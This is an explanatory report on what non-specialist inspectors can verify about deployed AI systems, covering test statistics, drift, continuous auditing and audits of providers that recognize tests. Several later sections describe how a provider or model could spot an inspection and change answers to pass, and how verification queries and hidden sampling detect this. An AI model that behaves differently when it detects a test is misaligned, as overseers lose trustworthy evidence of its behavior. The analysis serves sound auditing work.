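# What non-specialist periodic inspectors can verify about deployed AI behavior

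## What a periodic inspection is and what it would examine in an AI system

A periodic inspection is a check, repeated at intervals, of a product already in service. The inspector follows a fixed procedure and passes or fails the product. Cars go through one every year or two in many countries, and shop scales and mammography machines have similar inspections. Most inspectors could not design a braking system or an X-ray tube, and they don't need to, because someone else has already decided what to measure, how to measure it and which readings fail.

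AI systems now answer customers' complaints, screen job applicants and help doctors read scans. Inspecting them regularly is an obvious idea too, but it is much less clear what a person with a checklist and a few hundred queries could find out about a product that even specialists find hard to evaluate.

### Periodic inspection and other kinds of check

Periodic inspection follows type approval, in which specialists examine a design before anyone may sell it. Later inspections compare the product in service with what the specialists approved. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft revision of the EU's roadworthiness rules that is not yet law, an inspector may check whether a car's parts still match the safety and environmental characteristics in force at its approval. When permission to operate runs out, or the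 maker changes the product, the owner or maker may need to renew that permission, which is called recertification.

A specialist audit has little or no fixed procedure. Krywko's September 2026 report, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes a field with no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Chiodo also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role.

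Continuous monitoring differs from periodic inspection in its timing. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) contrast it with what they call periodic audits. Their examples of such audits are Gender Shades, a 2018 study of how unevenly commercial face-analysis systems performed across genders and skin types, and a 2019 test of more than a hundred face recognition systems by NIST, the US standards agency. Gender Shades was done only once, so it is "periodic" only in a loose sense. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build permanent infrastructure to take such measurements continuously. Continuous monitoring can catch a change in the week it happens, whereas an inspector who comes once a year has to infer how the system behaves between visits.

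Whittlestone and Clark also proposed that governments test only what a standard customer could get, without privileged access to the company. A non-specialist inspector would usually work under the same restriction, using a black-box test in which the inspector sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

The inspector has hours or weeks of training in the inspection procedure and none in building or researching AI systems. They work from a checklist, spend minutes to hours on each case, and get through a great many cases. The inspection therefore can't depend on an expert's hunch. If a question calls for judgment about whether an answer is subtly misleading, whoever writes the procedure has to turn it into something an inspector can count or tick, or leave it out. An inspection can go wrong through a false alarm, which fails a system that is in order, or through a miss, which passes one that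 is not. Even a low error rate matters when there are so many cases. Across 1,000 sound systems, a false alarm rate of 2 percent means 20 operators with a failed inspection and a fair complaint.

### Four levels of check

The Council of the EU sorts the checks in a vehicle inspection into four levels, which are fitment, condition, functioning, and performance. The same levels work for AI, though "identity" is a better name for the first.

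An identity check establishes whether the product in service is the approved one, or the same one as last time. On a car, the inspector looks for the given design, the specified part numbers and the required markings. Because cars now run on so much software, the draft adds "the valid software version including the integrity feature", meaning a built-in way to show that nobody has tampered with the software. For an AI system, the inspector can compare the version the provider reports with the version on the approval record. An inspector who doesn't want to rely on the provider's report can send the system a set of questions and compare its replies with stored answers from the approved or earlier system. This is harder than reading a part number, because most AI systems word their answers differently from one run to the next, so the comparison has to be statistical.

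A condition check covers visible damage, warning signals and faults that the system reports about itself. On a car, these include corrosion, loose fastenings and a lit malfunction lamp. The draft lists stored diagnostic trouble codes under fitment, but they fit better here because they are the car's own fault reports. Software has no physical wear, so a condition check of an AI system would rely almost only on self-reports. An inspector could check the operator's log for problems such as a content filter that has been failing since March with no one assigned to fix it. This would miss any fault that no one has built a warning for, because it would not appear in the log.

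In a function check, the inspector triggers a required feature and watches whether it works. A car inspector presses the pedal or flips the switch. For the regenerative brakes of a hybrid or electric car, one listed reason for failure is that the system does not noticeably slow the vehicle when the battery is less than full. The inspector can check this on a road test without instruments. For a customer-service chatbot, the inspector could type "I want to speak to a person" and see whether they reach one.

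A performance check measures how well a system performs and compares the result with a limit. The standard example is the brake tester, which measures braking force at the wheels. Under the draft, a passenger car first registered after the start of 2012 must reach a braking ratio (force relative to the vehicle's weight) of 58 percent, and an older one 50 percent. A car that reaches less than half its required ratio receives a more serious grade of failure. The AI version might be 300 questions with known answers and a rule that the system may get no more than, say, 15 wrong. Such a rule is easy to write, but the score directly measures only those 300 answers, whereas a brake tester measures more or less the same force that stops the car on the road. Someone still has to show how well the score represents the system's behavior with real users.

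Under the draft, an inspector can fail an anti-lock brake system if it is missing or damaged, its software version or integrity is wrong, its wiring is damaged, a warning device shows a malfunction, the car reports a fault over its electronic interface, or the system does not operate or operates implausibly. The entry sets no numeric limits. The entries for electronic brake systems and trailer stabilization follow much the same pattern, and the inspector uses the electronic interface only where the vehicle allows it and the necessary data is available. The parts of a vehicle that most resemble software are therefore checked for identity, condition and function, while numeric limits apply to the brakes as a whole. An AI inspection modeled on the brake test would go beyond what inspectors check in a car's own computers.

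### What can change, and how

People who open a chatbot are using a deployed AI system, which consists of a model and the standing instructions, filters, tools and serving software around it. Any of these can change overnight while the name and logo stay the same.

The model's weights are numerical parameters, adjusted in training, that help determine how an input turns into an output; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines them in nearly these words. Most people who hear of "a new model" think of new weights. Standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are text that the operator places before every conversation. They might set the tone, forbid some topics and state the company's refund policy, and anyone with the right password can edit them in a minute. Filters are separate programs that block or replace certain questions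 and answers. Tools are outside services the model can use, such as a search engine or a booking database, and a change in the database can alter the answers even if the model stays the same. Serving software runs the model on the provider's machines. It sets how randomly the model chooses words, how much of a long conversation the model can still process, how coarsely to round the weights to save money, and sometimes which of several models receives a question.

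A change to any of these parts is a system change, and it can make the system's behavior worse even when the weights stay the same. Suppose an airline edits its chatbot's standing instructions to make replies shorter, and the chatbot stops mentioning the deadline for refund claims.

An AI system's behavior can also get worse when nobody changes the system. For example, if a hospital buys a scanner whose images have slightly different contrast, an AI tool that reads them may start to miss small fractures. This is called input drift, where the users, data or setting change while the system stays the same. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023), which compares AI maintenance with car inspection at length, covers both such shifts and deliberate attacks on a model or its training data. It likens collision tests to a developer's internal robustness assessment, mechanical inspection to penetration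 testing and debugging, and health monitoring to tracking a model's behavior. In its scheme, the model's parameters are fixed at deployment, and when shifting data or an attack lowers performance, the developers collect new data or update the model. The paper's "AI model inspector" extracts statistics from the model, diagnoses a weakness and may retrain the model to remove it, which requires specialists and goes far beyond a quick roadside check.

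An inspector with a checklist needs a different test for each of the two kinds of drift. Sending last year's questions again and comparing the answers can reveal a change in the system but not input drift, because the inputs are the same. In the hospital example, the system would still read the old images correctly. To catch the problem, the inspector would need recent images from the new scanner and correct readings of them, which a radiologist would have to provide.

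### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Every car needs its own inspection because each one wears differently. One AI system may serve millions of people from the same provider's machines, so inspecting each user's "copy" would make no sense. The unit to inspect is a configuration, meaning one particular combination of weights, instructions, filters, tools and serving software. A single inspection covers everyone using that configuration, so the cost is shared and the inspection can be more thorough than a twenty-minute car check. A fault the inspector misses could also affect all of those users.

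Configurations are hard to count, though. An airline and a bank that rent the same model give it different standing instructions and different tools, so they run different systems. Providers may also serve free and paying users differently, or try out a new version on a fraction of their traffic. A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but users who appeared to work at AI labs tended to get more cautious answers. An inspector who signs in with a government email address may not see quite what the public sees. A related concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently.

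The other big difference is wear. Yearly inspections make sense for brake pads because they wear down at a roughly predictable rate, but stored model weights do not wear out. Chen and Das stretch the analogy to cover fatigue, arguing that a model that has been fixed can break again later, but an AI system changes mostly because its maker changes it. An update could arrive the day after a successful inspection, and the certificate would then describe a version no longer in use. It would make more sense to tie inspections to releases than to the calendar, or to require recertification after any substantial change, which depends on some way of knowing that a change has happened.

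The maker's control also gives it a chance that a car owner rarely has to game the inspection, which means improving the result without improving the behavior the result is supposed to reflect. The system usually stays on the maker's own servers throughout the inspection, and the maker may know the procedure as well as the inspector does. Under those conditions, gaming requires little more than a rule for choosing which requests the system handles carefully.

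### Who could order such checks at the end of 2026

European Union law provides some parts of a periodic inspection system. Enforcement of the AI Act began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities, including the market surveillance authorities that already police other products, handle most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. The AI Office would therefore oversee an assistant from a model's own maker, while a national authority would oversee a small retailer's chatbot built on another company's model.

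The AI Office can demand documents, get access to general-purpose models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office uses these powers when it sees a reason to, and it doesn't have to use any of them at regular intervals. One rule already in force requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, which a non-specialist can check in a minute.

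The Act's more demanding rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. An amending regulation of July 2026 delayed the rules to these dates. The Commission had argued for the delay because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards, which are intended partly to ensure that authorities "know what they need to check". An inspector's checklist would have to draw on standards like these.

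New York City's yearly bias audit, required since 2023, is the closest of these schemes in form to a periodic inspection. An employer there may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor uses records of the tool's past use to calculate the rate at which it selected people of each sex and race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A bookkeeper could do this calculation, but the law sets no pass mark for the ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, and that auditors need no approval from the city. The state comptroller has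 since called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Illinois has instead moved toward using specialists. From January 1, 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and may have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The audit covers compliance with the Act, chiefly whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic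 risks. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act does not explicitly require the auditor to query the model.

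## What a short standard test can show statistically

If an inspector sends a system 300 questions that specialists chose in advance and all 300 answers are acceptable, the system may still fail occasionally. Statistics can show how often it could fail and still plausibly produce this result. The calculation is valid only if the questions resemble what real users ask, the system treats the inspector like any other user, and the provider does not recognize the test.

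### What a clean result rules out

If each question has a chance p of failure, and one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of a clean answer is 1 − p and the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time, the inspector solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

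If an inspector sees no failures in 300 answers, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses the same reasoning. It reports no failures in 604 cases when testing a method for turning plain descriptions into a formal engineering language, and puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.5 percent for cases of the kind tested.

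The error bar that most people learn in school is useless here. It is based on the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed failure rate standing in for p. With no failures observed, that comes to zero, and the system looks perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, neither of which collapses in this way. For 0 failures in 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3 percent. (It is a little wider than the rule of three because it allows only 2.5 percent of doubt on the upper side.)

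An upper bound of 1 percent is weak assurance for a popular product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller once in 100,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such answers daily. That system would pass a 300-question inspection 997 times out of 1,000. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 answers with no failures. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

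Specialists can estimate the risk of bad outputs somewhat too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, which can be a small but real probability even if every answer so far has been fine. The method takes the ten riskiest queries, fits a straight line (on a transformed scale) between the level of risk and how rare queries that risky are, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method mostly relies on the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, and it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source.

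*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the difference. Specialists could use either method at type approval, but an inspector with black-box access can't alter the model and rarely sees word probabilities.

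A short test can find a rare failure if someone knows where to look. The painkiller error might be rare overall but turn up in one of every 20 conversations about combining that drug with alcohol. Sixty questions on that combination would expose it about 95 percent of the time. So a checklist can be good at catching known faults, especially after an incident elsewhere has revealed them, but it provides almost no evidence about unknown ones.

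### Noticing a change between inspections

Finding out whether a system has become worse is more expensive than finding out that it is roughly in order, because both the old and the new failure rates are uncertain. To compare rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each period is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of reporting a change that hasn't happened. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials in each period.

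| Failure rate rises from 1 percent to | Trials needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 2,300 |
| 3 percent | about 770 |
| 5 percent | about 280 |
| 10 percent | about 100 |
| 20 percent | about 40 |

The last figure is rough, and an exact test would need closer to 50. The square in the denominator has the largest effect on the result. With 300 questions, a system that fails 1 percent of the time produces three failures on average, and one that fails 2 percent of the time produces six. But the 1 percent system will produce six or more by chance about 8 percent of the time, so six failures are only weak evidence that the failure rate has risen. An inspector who asks 300 questions at each visit would notice a doubling about one time in six, but would almost certainly notice a rise to 20 percent, the kind of change that follows when someone accidentally deletes half the standing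 instructions.

The inspector needs fewer trials if specialists ask tens of thousands of questions at type approval. The old rate is then practically known, and noticing the doubling takes about 1,000 trials instead of 2,300. Asking the same questions each time also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently. Its example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. If each model gets different questions and answers each one once, two scores have to be 11 percentage points apart for the difference to be significant. This threshold falls to 8 points if both models get the same questions, and to between 2 and 4 if their scores are also averaged over repeated answers.

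Wang compared different models, but the gain should be at least as large for two versions of one system, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. However, getting ten answers to each of 164 questions takes 1,640 queries, and a provider can easily learn a question set that never changes.

### False alarms and a second test

A pass mark has the same problem as a comparison. Allowing at most 15 wrong answers in 300 sets a limit of 5 percent. A system with a true error rate of 4 percent is within that limit but would fail about 15 percent of the time. A system with a true error rate of 7 percent would pass about 10 percent of the time.

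When few systems are faulty, false alarms can outnumber real faults. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 systems, of which 1 percent are faulty, using a test that catches 90 percent of faulty systems and wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. Of the 100 faulty systems, 90 fail and 10 pass. Of the 9,900 sound systems, 495 fail. Only about 15 percent of the 585 failures are therefore real faults, even though most people would call the test quite accurate. A pass is much more reliable, since only about 1 in 1,000 of the systems that pass is faulty, but 99 in 100 were sound before the test.

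The usual remedy is to give the systems that fail a second, specialist test. Suppose specialists examine only the 585 that failed, rather than all 10,000, and catch 95 percent of the faulty ones while wrongly failing 1 percent of the sound ones. They would correctly fail about 86 faulty systems and wrongly fail about 5 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of the final failures would be real. Failing the short test should therefore lead to a referral, and the operator should lose nothing until the specialists have finished.

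Running the short test again would also help, but only if the errors were random. If a sound system failed because a question was badly worded, it will fail the same question next week. The second test therefore needs different questions and preferably a different kind of evidence, such as logs. It also can't catch the 10 faulty systems that passed the short test, because nobody refers them. The short test can be strict so that fewer faulty systems pass, but this gives the specialists more work.

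Testing in two stages can also reduce misses within a single system, as Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 prompts from a safety test to the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. The overall rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five repeats were enough to estimate how often the model failed, but far too few to identify which prompts could make it fail.

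They then used the five-repeat results to rank the apparently safe prompts by how likely they were to fail a deeper test. The top tenth, 493 prompts, included 201 that later failed, compared with about 79 expected from a random choice. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by how closely they resembled those that had already failed, did nearly as well, and software could apply it for an inspector. However, an automated judge labeled the answers, and it agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample. Because a single wrong label in 150 is enough to mark a prompt as failing, some of the newly found failures may be labeling errors.

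### Trials that are not independent

Repeating a question is useful only because an AI system can answer it differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system chooses words, but answers can differ even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most likely word. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change the order in which the machine adds numbers, and the resulting small rounding difference may change which of two almost equally likely words the system chooses.

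Turning the temperature down doesn't remove failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports failure rates of about 5.5 percent at temperature zero and 7.6 percent at temperature one, with 100 answers to each prompt. These averages mix prompts that always fail with prompts that fail occasionally, and an inspector who asks each question once can't tell them apart.

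The rule of three assumes independent trials, and many question sets violate this badly. A set of 300 questions may well be 30 questions, each worded ten ways. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school math problems built from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95 percent intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

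Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per family and ρ is how similar the results within a family are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). Qiu's ρ was 0.74. With ten variants per family, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. If the inspector's 30 reworded questions behaved like this, 300 clean answers would be worth about 39, and the upper bound would be about 8 percent instead of 1. Similarity is often much weaker. In a set of programming tasks, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04 for tasks from the same software project, and 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 random ones.

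The inspector usually can't work out ρ during a visit, but specialists could estimate it beforehand. Qiu found that widening the intervals with an estimate from a small pilot restored their coverage to between 93 and 98 percent for single-attempt scores on the math problems. A checklist could include the correction as a fixed multiplier.

No multiplier can correct for a cause that all the trials share. If the provider is testing a new version on some accounts but not the inspector's, all 300 answers come from the old version. A filter outage on the afternoon of the test would likewise affect every answer. Spreading the questions over several accounts and days is an easy precaution.

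### Reporting the uncertainty

A test score can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls on evaluators to state which one they mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions, and its error bars are wider because the test contains only some of them. Benchmark accuracy is enough for an inspector checking whether a system still matches its reference sample, but a pass mark meant to protect the public has to use generalized accuracy.

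NIST also shows why one average isn't enough. A group of models scored about 83 percent on two tasks: solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question fairly consistently, so the variation came from differences between questions. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the logic score, while adding questions would reduce it more for the table score.

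A useful certificate would state the number of questions, how many separate sources they came from, the number of repeats, the number of failures and the interval. It would also state who bears the burden of proof, which is a political choice. A system that makes 15 errors in 300 has an observed error rate of 5 percent, with a Wilson interval from about 3 to 8 percent. If the provider has to show that the true rate is below 5 percent, the system may make only 7 errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap between models is often noise even with a few thousand questions, and that allowing properly for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error. None of this is settled practice yet, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

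### How long a fault lasts between inspections

Even a perfect test finds a fault only when someone runs it. If inspections are a time T apart and a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between them, it goes undetected for T/2 on average. With yearly inspections, that is six months, rising to almost a year for a fault that begins just after an inspection.

Faults last longer when the test can miss them. If each inspection has an independent chance d of catching the fault, the average duration becomes T × (1/d − 1/2). With yearly inspections and 90 percent detection, the fault lasts a little over seven months on average. A 300-question test has a one-in-six chance of noticing a doubling from 1 to 2 percent, and at that detection rate the fault lasts more than five years on average. These figures also assume that each inspection compares the system with the approved version. If inspectors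 compare it only with last year's answers, a fault they miss once becomes part of the baseline.

Some faults are repaired before the next inspection. If an operator introduces a fault and repairs it a week later, a yearly inspection has about a 2 percent chance of falling within that week.

More frequent inspections detect changes sooner but produce more false alarms. Twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, give a sound system a 46 percent chance of failing at least once. Each test also has fewer questions if the yearly total is fixed. Asking 300 questions a month instead of 3,600 once a year catches large changes earlier but makes small ones harder to detect. A detector that needs few questions and shows only that the model has changed could help an inspector decide when to ask the rest.

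### Continuous auditing and its data

ETSI, a European standards body, wants to replace audits at fixed intervals with continuous assessment. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) argues that a traditional audit provides only a "snapshot", which may be good enough for a product that changes slowly but not for one whose model and data keep changing. Under its scheme, the provider collects the legal and technical requirements and translates them into measurable quantities with limits. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the limits and updates the system's status. It does this on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance. A certification body could connect its own software to the results and automatically renew or revoke a "living certificate".

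This deals with the update that arrives the day after a successful inspection. It can also detect input drift. One of ETSI's examples is a system that forecasts sales for an online shop. Every day, software compares recent data with the training data and calculates an index of how much they differ. The index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the system loses its conforming status and the provider plans to retrain it. The index measures only changes in the inputs, so somebody still has to check whether the forecasts have become worse.

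The objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from the company under examination. In ETSI's scheme, the provider defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics, maintains the measuring equipment and supplies the logs. If an outside auditor is involved, they have to verify or formally accept the scope and the metrics, and then judge the provider's evidence. The provider is liable for the integrity of that evidence, which gives it a reason to be honest but gives the auditor no independent way to check. Version control and integrity checks can show that nobody changed a log after the system wrote it, but not that the log was complete.

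Another of ETSI's examples shows how much an inspector must take on trust. A company's support assistant may leak personal data in at most 0.5 percent of its outputs and log entries, a limit the company's own engineers judged acceptable. The sample report gives a leak rate of 0.3 percent and a pass, but not the number of outputs the software scanned. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.8 percent. At the same leak rate, the software would have to scan about 4,000 outputs to bring the upper bound on the true rate just under the limit. ETSI's general rules call for providers to identify sources of uncertainty and recommend that they document the variability, but the sample report does neither.

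A short test could make such a feed more trustworthy. The inspector could send 300 questions as an ordinary user, keep the answers, and later ask to see those conversations in the provider's logs. If all 300 are there and unaltered, the rule of three puts the share of missing or altered conversations below about 1 percent, provided conversations are removed or altered at random. A provider that removes only embarrassing conversations would also pass, unless some of the inspector's questions had drawn an embarrassing answer.

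## Formal results on providers who recognize the test

The calculations so far assume that a provider answers an inspector as it would answer anyone else. It may not. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test, and an AI provider could do much the same. (A model may also recognize a test on its own, and the mathematics is the same either way.)

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in fairness audits of systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to shortlist a job applicant. Their numbers apply to those audits, but most of the reasoning also applies to any test with a pass mark.

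### How little a provider has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a game. The inspector sends n queries. The provider recognizes them and changes the system's real answers to m of them. It does not change the system itself, so ordinary users get the same answers as before.

The inspector measures the gap between the rates at which two groups get a favorable answer, and the provider passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. If the true gap on the inspector's queries is d and the smaller group has n_min queries, the provider has to change at least (d − ε) × n_min answers to pass, because each changed answer narrows the gap by at most 1/n_min. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider that is one percentage point over the tolerance needs to change only two answers.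 Similarly, if a test allows 15 errors in 300 questions and a system makes 30, the provider has to correct 15 answers.

This proposition counts the changes but doesn't establish whether an inspector could notice them. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an inspector with only one source of answers could not. Unless the test fails every provider, which would make it useless, some set of answers will pass. The provider can send those answers, and an honest provider with a good system might have sent the same ones. A pass on a black-box test alone therefore proves nothing about what ordinary users get. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the provider can change those answers too.

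A failure is more informative than a pass, because a provider that recognizes the test has no reason to make its answers worse. A bad answer is therefore evidence against the system whether or not the provider knew who was asking.

Choosing questions cleverly is of limited help, even against a more restrained provider. In the framework of *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), the provider must stand by every answer it gave during the audit but may afterwards change how the system answers everything else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling, because each answer leaves the provider free to answer every other question as it likes. A non-specialist can therefore use a random list without losing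 much. It also means that repeating last year's questions may show only that the provider has kept last year's answers.

### Verification queries

To catch changed answers, the inspector needs some queries to which they already know the system's ordinary answers. They could get these by asking the same questions beforehand through the provider's public service. If they mix k such verification queries into the test, the chance of catching the provider is, according to Godinot and colleagues (2026),

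1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Here n is the number of queries in the test, m is the number of answers the provider changes, and q is the probability that the provider can't tell a verification query from the other test queries and so can't deliberately leave its answer unchanged. Each verification query exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and the provider escapes detection only if none of the k verification queries exposes it.

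Suppose the provider changes 50 answers out of 1,000 and q is 0.9. Then qm/n is 0.045, and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.955³⁰, or about 75 percent, with 30 verification queries and about 99 percent with 100. Small changes are much harder to detect, so the hardest systems to catch are those just over the limit, whose providers need to change only a few answers to pass. If the provider changes only two answers in 400, 30 verification queries catch it about 13 percent of the time and 100 catch it 36 percent of the time.

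The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The verification queries are typical of those whose answers the provider changes. If the provider improves its answers only for women and all the verification queries concern men, the inspector will find nothing.
- Each verification query is a separate chance of detection, so 30 rewordings of one question don't count as 30.
- Someone can put a number on q, which in practice is a guess about what the provider is able to notice.
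- A single mismatch proves manipulation. This is reasonable for a system that always gives the same answer to the same question, but not for most chatbots. If an honest system gave a different answer 5 percent of the time, 100 verification queries would produce at least one mismatch in more than 99 percent of inspections.

### Making the test harder to recognize or fake

The most direct remedy is to send queries that the provider can't tell from normal traffic. The provider then can't improve the inspector's answers without improving everyone's, and the ordinary statistics apply again. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test of whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, and requires such queries because a provider could otherwise reroute suspicious-looking ones. The inspector would need ordinary accounts, questions worded as customers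 would word them, and unannounced visits. None of this takes technical training, but regulators usually have to announce their audits. If the provider still recognizes half the queries and answers those perfectly, an inspector will measure a 5 percent failure rate for a system that fails 10 percent of the time.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many inspectors pool their results to get a larger and more varied sample. However, some of them might work for the provider. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to bring a gap of 23 percentage points within the tolerance. The proposed defense collects results in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. With this defense, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. But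 Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider can't recognize the queries, which is hard to ensure.

A second source of answers helps when the provider recognizes the test. The inspector collects some answers through the official test channel and others through a channel the provider doesn't associate with the inspection, such as the public website, and counts how often they disagree. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this can work even when the two sources don't match perfectly. In their experiment on census data, the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 percent of the time. With 127 cross-checks in 750 total queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70 percent of the time. An honest provider would have produced about seven mismatches in 127 checks, so an auditor who wants few false alarms should accuse a provider only after finding around a dozen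 or more.

Someone other than the provider has to estimate the honest mismatch rate, because the provider could set it high enough to cover its own manipulation. Even an independent estimate may be high for chatbots. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that chatbots' consumer interfaces differed from their APIs (the connections that other software uses) in whether they displayed sources and in which websites they cited. The inspector only has to ask in two places and tick "same" or "different", but specialists have to decide how many differences are too many.

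An auditor can also use prior knowledge of plausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a set of cases with known correct outcomes. A provider that evens out its approval rates for the audit usually has to get some cases wrong, and too many errors reveal the manipulation. The set has to stay secret, because a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

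Even a secret set worked well only on an easy task. When models judged whether a celebrity in a photo was smiling, the gap that a provider could hide shrank toward zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. On harder tasks, such as predicting from census data whether someone had a job, honest models make many errors, and the provider could still hide part of the gap. The method also fails when the inspection tests correctness, because a cheating provider then gives correct answers, just as a good system would.

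The oblivious protocol of Godinot and colleagues (2026) lets the provider know that an audit is under way, but not which answers will count. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the inspector agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic digest that commits it to those answers.
3. The inspector picks a secret random sample and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
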